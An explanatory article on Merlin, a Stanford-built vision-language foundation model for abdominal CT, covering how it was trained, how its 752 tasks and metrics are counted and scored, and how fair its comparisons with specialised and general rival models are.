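# Merlin's 752 CT tasks and how it compares with specialised tools

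## What are specialised CT tools and foundation models, and how are they scored?

Merlin is an AI model that interprets 3D abdominal CT scans. A team led by Stanford University researchers built it with funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and *Nature* published the work on 4 March 2026. The team tested Merlin on 752 tasks, from spotting fluid around the lungs to predicting which healthy patients will develop diabetes, and compared it with other models for each type of task. According to the NIH news release that accompanied publication, *Automated CT scan analysis could fast-track clinical assessments* (2026), Merlin "exceeded or matched the specialist models across all tasks". Judging that claim requires knowing what a CT scan contains, how developers usually build medical AI, and what a few scores measure.

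### Abdominal CT and the radiology report

In computed tomography (CT), a narrow X-ray beam rotates quickly around the patient, and a computer turns the signals into cross-sections and stacks them into a 3D image, according to *Computed Tomography* (2022) from NIBIB, the NIH institute for biomedical imaging. The FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, compares the cross-sections to slices of bread in a loaf. An abdominal scan can contain more than 300 slices. Americans undergo over 85 million CT scans a year, and about a quarter cover the abdomen, according to *Merlin* (Blankemeier, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), the full account of the study.

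A radiologist reads the stack of images organ by organ and writes a report. Blankemeier and colleagues say that reading an abdominal scan often takes 20 minutes; NIH's *Machine learning analysis of CT scans* (2026), a research summary for the public, gives 20 minutes as the upper end. Use of medical imaging grows by about 6% a year, while the number of US training posts in radiology rose only from 1,011 in 2006 to 1,113 in 2020. Much of the interest in automation comes from this mismatch.

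The report has two main parts. The findings section records what the radiologist saw in each organ system, normal or not. The impression is shorter and contains the observations that matter most for the patient's care. A "finding" is anything visible on the scan that a radiologist would report, such as an enlarged spleen or a fractured vertebra.

One report in the Merlin study lists the pancreas as normal, although the patient had recently had a Whipple procedure, which removes part of it. The radiologist describes the surgery correctly further down, so Blankemeier and colleagues infer that a default template entry was left in by mistake. Such errors matter because Merlin is trained partly on radiologists' reports, and several of its tasks are scored against them.

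### One task, one tool

Most radiology AI so far consists of specialised tools, which are models that developers train for a single task, such as detecting one disease or outlining organs. They use supervised learning, in which experts first label each scan with the right answer. The developers then run the scans through the model repeatedly in batches. After each batch, the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to bring its output closer to the experts' answers.

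Specialised tools are hard to build mainly because they take so much expert time. Training a tool to outline kidneys requires someone to trace kidneys by hand. *State of the art review of AI in renal imaging* (Sheikhy, Dehghani Firouzabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes this as extremely slow work that often needs an experienced radiologist to do it or check it. The review also describes a typical tool that answers only one question. Nassiri and colleagues built a model that separates benign from malignant kidney masses but can't assess the liver. They tested it on 684 patients, and it scored 0.84 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

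A specialised tool can still cover a lot of anatomy. *Language-Guided Segmentation of Medical Images*, a review, reports that TotalSegmentator outlines 104 structures on CT after training on more than a thousand curated scans. It produces only outlines, so judging whether the liver is diseased is a separate task that would ordinarily need a different model.

The main drawback of specialised CT tools is their narrowness. Blankemeier and colleagues point out that developers usually start from scratch for each new task, with fresh expert labels, even when the scan type and body part stay the same. But developers can tune every design choice to the one task, and a hospital can check one task more easily than several hundred.

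The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, a public list of AI devices that companies may sell in the United States, gives a rough measure of the market. *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) reports that the list held 1,614 devices in September 2026, of which 1,230 (76%) were in radiology. The Merlin paper's figures, 882 devices with 671 in radiology, date from May 2024. The list grew by 83% between those dates, while radiology's share stayed at 76%.

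A place on the list is weak evidence that a device helps patients. By Mesko's count, 1,553 of the devices were cleared through a route called 510(k), which requires a company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched a trial registry and the medical literature for studies of the devices. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

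### One model, many tasks

Developers train a foundation model once on a broad body of data, then use it for many tasks, either as it is or after some adaptation. NIH describes such models as trained on large "unlabeled" datasets. In Merlin's case, this means that nobody labelled the scans specifically to train an AI. But each scan came with a radiologist's report and diagnosis codes recorded during ordinary care, and Merlin's training used both. These records serve as labels without extra annotation work, and they cover whatever was found in the patients rather than one disease chosen in advance.

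Merlin is also a vision-language model, which means it learns from images and text together. Its image encoder turns a scan into a long list of numbers called an embedding, and its text encoder does the same for a passage of writing. Training moves the embedding of a scan towards the embedding of its own report and away from those of other patients' reports. Cosine similarity measures how close two embeddings are. If you picture them as arrows, it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. After training, a program can compare any scan with any sentence.

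There are three common ways to put such a model to work, and they differ in how much further training each involves.

In zero-shot use, a model performs a task without training on labelled examples of it. To look for ascites, which is free fluid in the abdomen, Merlin's developers wrote a set of phrases that affirm it ("large volume ascites present") and a set that deny it ("no ascites"). The program computes the scan's average similarity to each set and chooses the set with the higher average. Ascites is not a new subject for Merlin, though, because the reports in its training data describe it wherever radiologists saw it and thought it worth recording.

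A linear probe is a small classifier that developers train on the embeddings while the model stays frozen. It multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability. With an embedding of 2,048 numbers, one yes-or-no question takes 2,048 weights and a constant, which is very few by the standards of modern AI. Researchers like to compare models with probes because nothing else changes, so the result shows how much useful information the embeddings already hold.

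Fine-tuning changes a model the most because it continues the model's own training on labelled examples of the new task. This can adapt the model's embeddings to the task, but it takes more computing and carries a greater risk of fitting the quirks of a small set of examples. For example, Merlin's developers fine-tuned it to predict chronic disease five years ahead.

### The scores

For a yes-or-no question, a model typically produces a number for each scan, which is higher when the condition looks more likely. Someone then chooses a threshold above which the number counts as a yes. Precision, recall and the F1 score measure performance at one threshold.

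Take 100 scans, 10 of which show fluid around the lung, and a model that flags 12 scans and is right about 8 of them. Precision is the share of alarms that are right: 8 out of 12, or 0.67. Recall is the share of real cases that the model catches: 8 out of 10, or 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall),

which comes to 0.73 here. The harmonic mean stays near the lower of its two ingredients, so a model cannot buy a good F1 with recall alone. Flagging all 100 scans would give a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.10. The ordinary average of those is a respectable 0.55, and the F1 is 0.18.

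F1 also depends on how common the condition is among the test scans. In their zero-shot test, Blankemeier and colleagues used equal numbers of positive and negative scans for each finding. A program that labels every scan positive would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1 on that test, which gives an F1 of 0.667. An F1 of 0.7 is therefore only slightly better than labelling every scan positive, though it would be impressive for a rare disease in a natural mix of patients.

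How much a model is adapted can also change its score considerably. OpenCLIP is a general image-and-text model that works on two-dimensional images, and the Merlin team trained a version of it on single slices from abdominal scans. Across 30 findings, it averaged an F1 of 0.423 with a linear probe and 0.576 after full fine-tuning. A comparison between two models therefore means little unless both were adapted to the same degree.

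AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. It needs no threshold. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. If one of 100 scans shows a rare disease and the model ranks it tenth, that scan is above 90 of the 99 healthy ones, so the AUROC is 0.91.

Merlin's average AUROC is 0.812 across 692 phenotypes, which are disease categories made by grouping related hospital diagnosis codes. The NIH news release correctly says that Merlin could tell which of two scans was more likely to go with a given code over 81% of the time. The later NIH summary misreported this as "81% accuracy" at predicting the correct diagnosis. Accuracy is the share of all scans that a model classifies correctly. The average phenotype in the test applies to 3.1% of scans, so a program that always answered no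 would be about 97% accurate but have an AUROC of only 0.5.

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is the average precision over all thresholds. It shows false alarms that AUROC can hide. In the rare disease example, a doctor has to go through ten alarms to catch the one real case, so the AUPRC is 0.10, even though the same ranking has an AUROC of 0.91. Random guessing gives an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of positives, which is about 0.031 for Merlin's phenotypes. Merlin averages 0.142, more than four times as much. At that precision, a doctor would still see far more false alarms than true ones.

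The Dice score measures how well a model's outline of an organ matches the reference outline, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. It is twice the shared volume divided by the sum of the two volumes. If the reference outline of a kidney contains 100 voxels (the 3D equivalent of pixels), the model's outline contains 80, and they share 72, the Dice score is 144 ÷ 180, or 0.80. The Dice score is the same as the F1 score, calculated over voxels instead of scans.

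Recall@1 measures how often a model matches a scan to the right report. The model receives a scan and a pool of reports, including the scan's own, and ranks the reports by similarity to the scan. If the right report comes first for 48 of 64 scans, Recall@1 is 0.75. The difficulty depends heavily on the size of the pool, since a random guess is right 1 time in 64 with 64 reports but only 1 time in 1,024 with 1,024.

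### Relative gains and gains in points

A difference between two scores can look large or modest depending on how an author expresses it. In the zero-shot test on 30 findings, Merlin reached an average F1 of 0.741. The next-best model, a version of OpenCLIP that processes a scan's slices separately and then merges the results, reached 0.632. The gap is 0.109, which is about 11 points on a scale of 100, or 17% of OpenCLIP's score. Both figures are correct, but a reader who mistakes "17% higher" for 17 points will overestimate the lead by about half.

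The percentage difference also depends on which score is the base. Blankemeier and colleagues write that the rival's score was 17.0% lower than Merlin's, but it was 15% lower, measured against Merlin's 0.741. Merlin's score was 17% higher than the rival's. The error is small here, but relative and absolute differences diverge much more when scores are low. For example, a rise in AUPRC from 0.02 to 0.04 is a gain of 100%, or two points.

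Neither form shows how much of a gap could be due to chance in the choice of test scans. The Merlin paper therefore reports 95% confidence intervals, which for most tasks come from scoring 1,000 random resamples of the test set. In this comparison, Merlin's interval runs from 0.727 to 0.755 and the rival's from 0.613 to 0.647, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

A program that always answers yes is a useful baseline for comparing the two models. If the team computed F1 in the standard way, for the positive class, this program would score 0.667 on a balanced set, about 7 points below Merlin and about 3 points above the rival model. The rival could still be useful, because a model with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.49 would also score about 0.63, and a doctor might well prefer its few, mostly correct alarms to a program that flags everyone.

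## How was Merlin built and trained?

Blankemeier and colleagues took Merlin's scans, reports and diagnosis codes from the records of Stanford's medical centre. The collection holds 25,528 abdominal scans from 18,321 patients, dating from December 2012 to October 2018. About 37% of the patients were inpatients and 35% came through the emergency department. The team divided the scans into three sets:

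| Set | Scans | Patients | Report tokens | Diagnosis codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 15,331 | 11,010 | 6.04 million | 1.84 million |
| Validation | 5,060 | 3,644 | 1.99 million | 0.56 million |
| Test | 5,137 | 3,667 | 2.03 million | 0.60 million |

Tokens are words or pieces of words. The average training scan comes with about 390 tokens of text and 120 codes.

No patient is in more than one of the sets used to train and test Merlin, so the model could not do well on a test scan simply because it had trained on another scan of the same patient. The Merlin paper's sentence on this point is garbled. Read literally, it rules out several scans of one patient within a single set, but the training set has far more scans than patients. The separation is clear from the patient counts for each set, which add up to exactly 18,321, the total number of patients. *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), a paper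 on another CT model, also describes the sets as having no patients in common.

### From hospital records to training data

A CT examination usually produces several series of images, and the Merlin team kept the one with the most slices for training. That series might have been taken before contrast dye was injected, while the radiologist's report describes how the organs look with the dye in them, so the team checked the chosen series with a program that recognises the phase of a scan. The program classed 97% of them as portal venous, the phase in which dye fills the veins running from the gut to the liver, and only 0.26% as non-contrast.

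Scans differ in how finely they divide the body, so a program converts them all to one format. It first resamples each scan so that every voxel measures 1.5 × 1.5 mm within a slice and 3 mm from one slice to the next. CT intensities are in Hounsfield units, where air is −1,000 and water is 0. The program next clips the intensities to between −1,000 and 1,000 and rescales them to between 0 and 1, so water becomes 0.5 and metal becomes 1. Finally, it crops or pads the scan to 224 × 224 × 160 voxels.

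The resulting volume has about 8 million voxels and covers 34 × 34 × 48 cm, so the flanks of a large patient can fall outside it. It also has a lower resolution than the original scan, and Blankemeier and colleagues expect higher resolution to improve the model.

The dataset contains 16,553 different diagnosis codes from two editions of ICD, the international system for classifying diseases. An existing mapping groups them into 1,692 phenotypes, arranged from general to specific. If a patient has a specific phenotype, the team also marks the broader ones above it as present. Each patient's codes become a list of 1,692 ones and zeros. These labels are only loosely tied to the image because they describe the whole hospital visit and some correspond to nothing visible in the abdomen.

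The team kept only the findings section of the radiologist's report. They did not train Merlin on the impressions, so they could later use these to test it on unfamiliar text.

### The two encoders

Merlin's image encoder is a ResNet152, a convolutional network with 152 layers. Each convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called kernels, across the image and computes how strongly each spot matches each kernel's pattern. Early layers typically detect edges and textures, and later ones combine these into larger shapes.

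Developers often start such a network from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs. The kernels in these pretrained networks are two-dimensional, so the team "inflated" them by copying their weights across the third dimension. A 3 × 3 kernel, for example, becomes a 3 × 3 × 3 kernel made of three stacked copies of the original. If the original responded to an edge in a photograph, the inflated version responds to a surface that runs through neighbouring slices. Training can then change each copy separately.

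The encoder's last layer represents the scan as a grid of 7 × 7 × 10 positions, with 2,048 numbers at each. Each position corresponds to a cube of the body about 5 cm on a side, although its numbers also depend on the surroundings. Merlin condenses this grid into one embedding for the whole scan. The version it compares with text has 512 numbers.

The team also tried newer designs. When trained on diagnosis codes alone, the ResNet152 reached an AUROC of 0.801 across phenotypes, compared with 0.789 for the best ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network, and 0.736 for a Swin Transformer. The Swin result is weak evidence against transformers for CT, because their computing demands limited that model to 3 million weights. A ResNet with 50 layers scored 0.798, so the ResNet152's extra depth improved the score only slightly.

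The text encoder is Clinical Longformer, a language model for medical text that accepts up to 4,096 tokens. This limit matters because 21% of the findings sections exceed 512 tokens. OpenCLIP's text encoder accepts only 77 tokens, and the encoder in BiomedCLIP, a similar model for biomedical images, accepts 256.

### The two losses

A loss is a number that measures how far a model's output is from the desired one, and training changes the model's weights to lower it. Merlin has one loss for diagnosis codes and another for reports, and is trained on both at once.

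For the codes, Merlin produces a probability p for each of the 1,692 phenotypes. Let y be 1 if the patient has the phenotype and 0 if not. The binary cross-entropy loss for that phenotype is

loss = −[y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)].

If the patient has ascites and Merlin gives it a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11. At a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.30, more than 20 times as high, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily. The loss is usually averaged over all phenotypes.

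Free text has no fixed list of answers. The loss for reports, called InfoNCE, instead sets up a matching test within each batch. The training program computes the cosine similarity s(i, j) between every scan i and every report j in the batch. For scan i, the loss is

loss(i) = −ln[exp(s(i, i) ÷ τ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(s(i, j) ÷ τ)].

The expression in square brackets is the probability that the model assigns to the scan's own report, out of all the reports in the batch. The temperature τ controls how much small differences in similarity count, and a lower τ makes them count for more. Here is an invented batch of three patients, with τ = 0.1:

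| | Report A | Report B | Report C | Probability of own report | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| Scan B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| Scan C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

For scan A, dividing the similarities by 0.1 gives 6, 4 and 1, and their exponentials are 403.4, 54.6 and 2.7. Report A's share of the total is 403.4 ÷ 460.7, or 0.88, and its negative logarithm is 0.13. The average loss over the three scans is 0.29, compared with ln 3, or 1.10, for blind guessing.

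Most of the loss comes from scan B, which is as similar to report A as to its own report. Training changes the weights to make scan B more similar to report B and less similar to the other two. If the similarity between scan B and report B rose to 0.7 and nothing else changed, scan B's loss would fall from 0.72 to 0.13. In the standard form of the method, the program also runs the test from reports to scans and averages the two losses.

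If report A mentions ascites (free fluid in the abdomen) and report B doesn't, an image encoder that responds to the fluid can tell the two patients apart. Training therefore favours weights that detect the fluid, without anyone having to mark it on the scan.

### Splitting reports by organ

Full reports can make the matching test too easy. If only one patient in a batch has lost a kidney, that detail identifies the right report, and information about the other organs adds little. Blankemeier and colleagues suspected that training would overfit to such short, conspicuous passages. Full reports are also very different from the short phrases, such as "no ascites", that Merlin is given in zero-shot use.

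A program splits each report into 12 anatomical sections, including the spleen, the pancreas, the kidneys and the part of the chest visible on the scan. Training alternates between full reports and single sections. When Merlin trains on sections, all the texts in a batch cover the same anatomy, so it might have to match 18 scans to 18 descriptions of the spleen. If the program can't find the section in a report, it uses the full report.

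If training uses the sections equally often, each one appears in one step out of 24. Merlin goes through the training set 100 times, so it compares each scan with that scan's spleen section only about four times.

Splitting the reports worsens a weakness of InfoNCE. Stanford's radiologists describe normal organs with a standard template, so many texts in a batch may read "spleen: normal", but the loss treats only one of them as correct for each scan. If 12 of the 18 texts are identical, even a perfect model can give the correct one a probability of at most 1 in 12, and the loss for those patients can't fall below 2.48. *Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining* (2026) tests a possible remedy on Merlin's data. A language model extracts individual statements from the reports, and the training targets account for which statements are compatible with which scans.

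### A week on one GPU

Training took about 160 hours on a single NVIDIA A6000, a graphics processor (GPU) with 48 GB of memory. With 18 scans per batch, one pass through the training set took 852 steps of about seven seconds each.

A batch of 18 is the most that fits in the GPU's memory, even though the program stores many numbers at reduced precision and recalculates intermediate results instead of keeping them. In a larger batch, the model compares each scan with more wrong reports as well as the right one, and Blankemeier and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger batches improved contrastive training. *Jolia* (2026), a paper on another CT model, describes a batch of 48 spread over eight H100s, which are data-centre GPUs much faster than the one used for Merlin.

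In a June 2024 preprint, Blankemeier and colleagues contrasted their single GPU with the "hundreds of GPUs" that conventional vision-language models need. The 160 hours cover only the training of Merlin itself, not the many other versions the team trained to find the recipe. Other CT models can now also be trained with little compute. The image encoder in *ORGANIC3D* (2026), which trained partly on Merlin's scans, took 22 hours on four H100s.

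### Which parts of the recipe matter

The team ran an ablation study, training versions of Merlin with parts changed or removed to measure what each part contributes. The table gives the average zero-shot F1 on 30 findings, with 95% confidence intervals, and Recall@1 for matching a scan to its own findings section among 64.

| Version | Zero-shot F1 | Recall@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 0.741 (0.727–0.755) | 0.696 |
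| Codes first, then reports | 0.735 (0.719–0.748) | 0.561 |
| Reports only, no codes | 0.730 (0.714–0.744) | 0.692 |
| Random starting weights | 0.698 (0.681–0.711) | 0.583 |
| No report splitting | 0.656 (0.640–0.671) | 0.726 |

Report splitting makes the largest difference to zero-shot detection. Without it, F1 drops by 8.5 points, to slightly below the 0.667 that answering yes every time would score. The paper's text gives the drop as 7.9 points, which matches the average for two versions without splitting, the one in the table and one that was trained on codes first and scored 0.669. But splitting makes Merlin slightly worse at matching scans to full reports. Blankemeier and colleagues attribute this to the training text, which after splitting is more like zero-shot phrases and less like full reports.

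Starting Merlin's training with weights learned from everyday photographs, instead of random weights, improved F1 by 4 points and Recall@1 by 11 points.

The diagnosis codes add little. Removing them lowers F1 by 1.1 points, and the confidence intervals overlap. Those intervals reflect only chance in the choice of test scans, not variation between training runs, which could well be as large as this gap. Blankemeier and colleagues acknowledge that reports account for "the vast majority of the gains" and that codes may not be worth the trouble where they are hard to obtain. The order of training matters more. When the team trained on codes first and added reports later, Recall@1 was far lower than with no codes at all. The codes are still useful in practice because they give Merlin a built-in output for each phenotype.

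Randomly altering images during training is a common way to get more varied examples from a small dataset. The team tried a mild version, with small changes of scale, noise and contrast, and a stronger one that added rotations and mirror images. Both lowered zero-shot F1, and the stronger one lowered it more. The team thinks this is because an altered scan may no longer match its report. For example, a mirrored scan can show fluid around the right lung while the report still describes it on the left.

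### What more data would bring

Merlin's training set is small next to those of some other CT models. The comparison in *Jolia* lists 86,411 scans for Pillar-0's chest model and 229,619 for a model called SPECTRE. To estimate what more data would bring, Blankemeier and colleagues trained Merlin on 1%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 100% of the training set and fitted curves to the scores:

F1 = 0.458 × D^0.0524

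AUROC = 0.479 × D^0.0568

D is the number of scans with reports, F1 is the score for zero-shot findings, and AUROC is the score for phenotypes. Doubling D raises each score by about 4%, multiplying F1 by 2^0.0524 (1.037) and AUROC by 2^0.0568 (1.040). Twice as many scans would therefore raise Merlin's actual F1 from 0.741 to about 0.77 and its AUROC from 0.812 to about 0.84. By the same formula, reaching an F1 of 0.9 would take roughly 400,000 scans, or 26 times the present training set.

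Such projections are risky. At 15,331 scans, the end of the measured range, the curves give an F1 of 0.759 and an AUROC of 0.828, both almost 2 points above Merlin's actual scores. The gains may therefore be shrinking faster than the formulas imply. The AUROC formula also reaches 1.0, the maximum possible score, at about 425,000 scans and then exceeds it. Datasets of nearly that size already exist. *RADAR*, another model for abdominal CT, was trained on more than 400,000 scans. Blankemeier and colleagues also note that they chose Merlin's architecture for the present amount of data, and that a larger dataset may call for a different one.

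### What the team released

Blankemeier and colleagues have released the code, the trained weights and nearly all the scans and reports. The software package can produce embeddings, phenotype probabilities, five-year disease predictions and draft reports, but outlining organs requires separate code. The weights are a file of about 1 GB, released under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use.

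The released dataset contains 25,494 scans with their reports, 34 fewer than the study used. The team checked the scans and reports by hand for personal information before release. The dataset's terms are stricter than those for the model weights. Stanford's AIMI centre, which distributes the data, lets researchers use its datasets free for non-commercial work under data use terms but requires a licence for commercial use, according to its web page *AIMI Shared Datasets*.

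The paper describes the release as scans and reports and does not mention diagnosis codes. Outside groups can still train the reports-only version, which came within about a point of the full training method in zero-shot F1. *Reference-Guided Data Curation for 3D Medical Vision-Language Pretraining* (2026) trains Merlin's architecture this way, using only a contrastive loss and the same batch size of 18 per GPU. *ORGANIC3D* fine-tunes COLIPRI, an existing chest CT model, on Merlin's scans and a public set of chest scans. Johns Hopkins University's *Merlin Plus* adds outlines of organs, blood vessels and ducts to the released scans. AI models generated these outlines, so tools trained on them may reproduce those models' mistakes.

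## What are the 752 tasks, and what was Merlin compared with?

Blankemeier and colleagues tested Merlin on six groups of tasks, and the total of 752 is their sum:

31 findings + 692 phenotypes + 2 matching tasks + 6 future diseases + 1 report-writing task + 20 organs = 752

Phenotypes make up 92% of the 752 tasks, and a single output layer predicts them all. Of Merlin's 1,692 phenotypes, the team scored the 692 that had more than 20 positive cases among the test scans. Many of these overlap because broader phenotypes include more specific ones, so the total of 752 is a poor guide to how many different things Merlin can do.

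The size of the other groups depends on how the team counted tasks. The team tested matching from scan to report and from report to scan, but counted only the first towards the 752. Report writing counts as one task, although the team scored 13 sections of the report separately. Outlining organs counts as 20 tasks, although one model draws all the outlines and eight of the 20 "organs" are vertebrae or the sacrum.

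The abstract in *Nature* gives 30 findings instead of 31. Three radiologists helped the team choose those 30, and the 31st appears to be vertebral fracture, which the team tested separately on a public set of spine scans called VerSe. One table in the supplement lists 691 phenotypes instead of 692. The total of 752 appears in the June 2024 preprint by Blankemeier and colleagues, and it stayed the same when the team later added chest scans, many more abdominal scans from outside sources, and several rival models.

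| Group | Tasks | Further training for the task | Source of the right answer | Main metric | Main rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findings from a text description | 31 | None | Report text; fracture grades for VerSe | F1 | OpenCLIP, BiomedCLIP and versions of them |
| Phenotypes | 692 | None after the main training | Diagnosis codes from the same hospital visit | AUROC, AUPRC | Other networks that the team trained on the same codes |
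| Matching scans to reports | 2 | None | The scan's own report | Recall@1 | OpenCLIP, BiomedCLIP |
| Disease within five years | 6 | Fine-tuning | Later diagnosis codes | AUROC | Merlin's network without Merlin's training |
| Report writing | 1 | Training with an added language model | The radiologist's report | Four measures of text similarity | RadFM |
| Organ outlines | 20 | Training with an added decoder | Reference outlines | Dice | nnU-Net |

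The paper describes phenotype prediction as needing no adaptation. The team did no further training for it, but had already trained Merlin on phenotype labels from 15,331 scans. This is ordinary supervised learning, much like the training of a specialised tool. Only the findings and matching tasks, about 4% of the total, are zero-shot.

### Where the right answers come from

For 731 of the 752 tasks, the answer counted as correct comes from a routine radiology report or from diagnosis codes. The paper describes no check against pathology results and no new expert reading of these scans. Merlin's scores on these tasks therefore measure agreement with hospital records, so detecting a tumour that the radiologist missed would count as an error.

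The team labelled scans for the 30 findings by searching the reports for phrases that affirm or deny each one, then reviewed the labels by hand. Scans whose reports don't mention a finding, or describe it in unusual words, are likely to be left out for that finding, and these may include some of the hardest cases. The same phrases serve as Merlin's prompts, so on the Stanford test scans the prompts resemble the wording of the reports Merlin trained on.

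Vertebral fracture is the only finding whose labels don't depend on routine reports. They come from the VerSe dataset, which includes a fracture grade for every thoracic and lumbar vertebra. But the team also used those grades to choose which part of a fractured spine to give Merlin, while for scans without fractures it used the centre. Merlin's score could partly reflect this difference in cropping.

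Merlin's phenotypes are "phecodes". Bastarache explains in *Using Phecodes for Research with the Electronic Health Record* that researchers originally developed these to look for links between common genetic variants and many diseases at once. With phecodes, researchers can quickly sort patients by whether they have each of thousands of conditions. The most common group among Merlin's test scans is abdominal pain, at 68%, which is a symptom and often the reason for the scan. Grouping codes can also blur the difference between past and present illness. For example, Blankemeier and colleagues describe a personal history of pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) and acute pulmonary heart disease as codes with a similar underlying meaning.

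In the future-disease tasks, an illness counts as starting when its first diagnosis code is recorded. A patient who has undetected diabetes on the day of the scan, and whose doctor records it a year later, therefore counts as having developed it after the scan. Finding such patients would be useful, but it is closer to detecting disease than to predicting it.

The organ outlines have the most direct reference answers, because people checked them against the images. They come from the public dataset behind the outlining tool TotalSegmentator. In *TotalSegmentator*, Wasserthal, Breit and colleagues (2022) report that they used public models, where these existed, to draft outlines, which people then corrected. After the first five patients, the team trained a preliminary nnU-Net, a segmentation model, to draft further outlines, and retrained it as the number of corrected scans grew. Two physicians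 supervised the work, and people reviewed the outlines for all 1,204 scans. Because many reference outlines began as nnU-Net drafts, the comparison with Merlin may slightly favour nnU-Net.

### General models and specialised rivals

Most of the models Merlin was compared with are general models or networks that the Merlin team trained itself, although NIH describes them as "state-of-the-art models, specializing in each task type".

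For findings and matching, the team first compared Merlin with two 2D vision-language models, OpenCLIP and BiomedCLIP. BiomedCLIP was trained on 15 million pairs of images and text from scientific articles (*BiomedCLIP*, 2023). Neither model can take in a whole CT scan, so the team fed them one slice at a time and averaged the similarity between each slice and the prompt. Averaging makes small abnormalities harder to detect. If a kidney stone is visible on 4 of 160 slices, for example, those slices make up only 2.5% of the average. When the team used only the best-matching slice, F1 rose by 32% for BiomedCLIP and 29% for OpenCLIP.

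The team also trained 2D models on Merlin's data, using the same codes and split reports. These were OpenCLIP, BiomedCLIP and a new model, ResnetCLIP, which combines a 2D version of Merlin's image network with Merlin's text encoder. Each training example used one random slice from a scan, so a slice through the pelvis could be paired with a description of the spleen, which it doesn't show.

"Lifted" models are a fairer test because they use every slice. The 2D encoder turns the 160 slices into 160 embeddings, a small network reduces these to 64, and a further step merges them into a single embedding of 512 numbers. The small network learns how to combine the slices, so a finding that appears on only a few of them isn't necessarily lost in an average. But the team trained these models for only 10 passes through the data, compared with 100 for Merlin. Memory limits also kept the batches to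 2 scans for ResnetCLIP, 8 for OpenCLIP and 16 for BiomedCLIP, compared with 18 for Merlin. With a batch of two, there is only one wrong report for each scan in the matching test. Longer training or larger batches might have narrowed Merlin's lead.

The team also compared Merlin with two models trained only on 3D images. One is Swin UNETR, a transformer-based network for medical images, and the other has the same ResNet152 design as Merlin. The team trained both to fill in missing parts of a scan, recognise rotated pieces and match altered copies of the same piece. This training included no reports, so the models can't compare a scan with a sentence, and the team tested them with linear probes and fine-tuning. Because the ResNet152 shares Merlin's architecture, comparing the two shows how much Merlin gains from reports and codes.

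The team also compared Merlin with other foundation models that can process CT scans. Microsoft's MedImageInsight processes each slice separately, so the team took the median of the results. Google's CT Foundation is available only through an online interface that accepts a scan and returns an embedding of 1,408 numbers. Google hasn't disclosed the model's weights, training method or preprocessing, so the team could train classifiers on the embeddings but couldn't fine-tune the model.

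On chest scans, which are outside the 752 tasks, Merlin was compared with three other foundation models: CT-CLIP, M3FM and CT-FM. *Generalist foundation models from a multimodal dataset for 3D computed tomography* describes how CT-CLIP learns by matching chest scans to their reports. This is essentially Merlin's method applied to another part of the body.

RadFM, the model compared with Merlin on report writing, is even less specialised. *Towards Generalist Foundation Model for Radiology by Leveraging Web-scale 2D&3D Medical Data* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents it as a generalist model for radiology. Its initial training data included 15.5 million 2D images and 500,000 3D scans from CT, X-rays, MRI and other types of imaging. It can also answer questions and suggest diagnoses. The Merlin team chose it because its training data included abdominal CT. Merlin's report writer was trained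 on Stanford reports, but the paper describes no such training for RadFM. Since the test measures similarity to Stanford reports, Merlin had a large advantage in style as well as content.

For phenotypes and future disease, the team mainly compared Merlin with its own variants and with other networks trained on the same data. For future disease, the main comparison was with Merlin's image network starting from weights learned on everyday photographs. These comparisons are good evidence that Merlin's training helps, since little else differs. They don't show whether Merlin beats the best existing tool for predicting a specific disease, such as osteoporosis.

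nnU-Net is the clearest specialised rival. It is a framework for outlining structures in medical images that adjusts its own settings to each dataset, and Wasserthal and colleagues describe it as the standard for this work. The Merlin team trained nnU-Net and Merlin on the same 293 scans, within the same framework, and tested them on 34 others. This is a reasonably fair way to compare two starting points. It isn't a comparison with the finished TotalSegmentator, which is also an nnU-Net but trained on 1,082 patients.

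### The missing rivals

The Merlin study did not compare the model with any commercial product or radiologist. Blankemeier and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, saying that "the limited number of publicly-available baselines for abdominal CT, especially VLM baselines" (vision-language model baselines) makes it hard to judge how well their methods work relative to others.

The shortage is real for vision-language models, but specialised tools existed for some of the tasks. TotalSegmentator, for example, is free to download. The Merlin team took its six chronic diseases from a 2022 study, also led by Blankemeier, of a model that predicts chronic disease from abdominal CT. The Merlin paper doesn't list that model among those it compares with Merlin. It also cites a pancreatic cancer detector by Cao and colleagues without testing Merlin against it. That comparison would have needed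 other scans, because the detector works on scans without contrast dye and Merlin's dataset has almost no scans of that kind.

### NIH's role and its claim

NIH helped fund the study through its institutes for biomedical imaging, for heart, lung and blood diseases, and for arthritis and skin diseases. It also lists the federal health research agency ARPA-H and the Promedica Foundation as funders. According to the paper, the funders had no part in the design, analysis or writing. So the developers ran the comparisons on their own model, and NIH's news release about the results comes from a funder.

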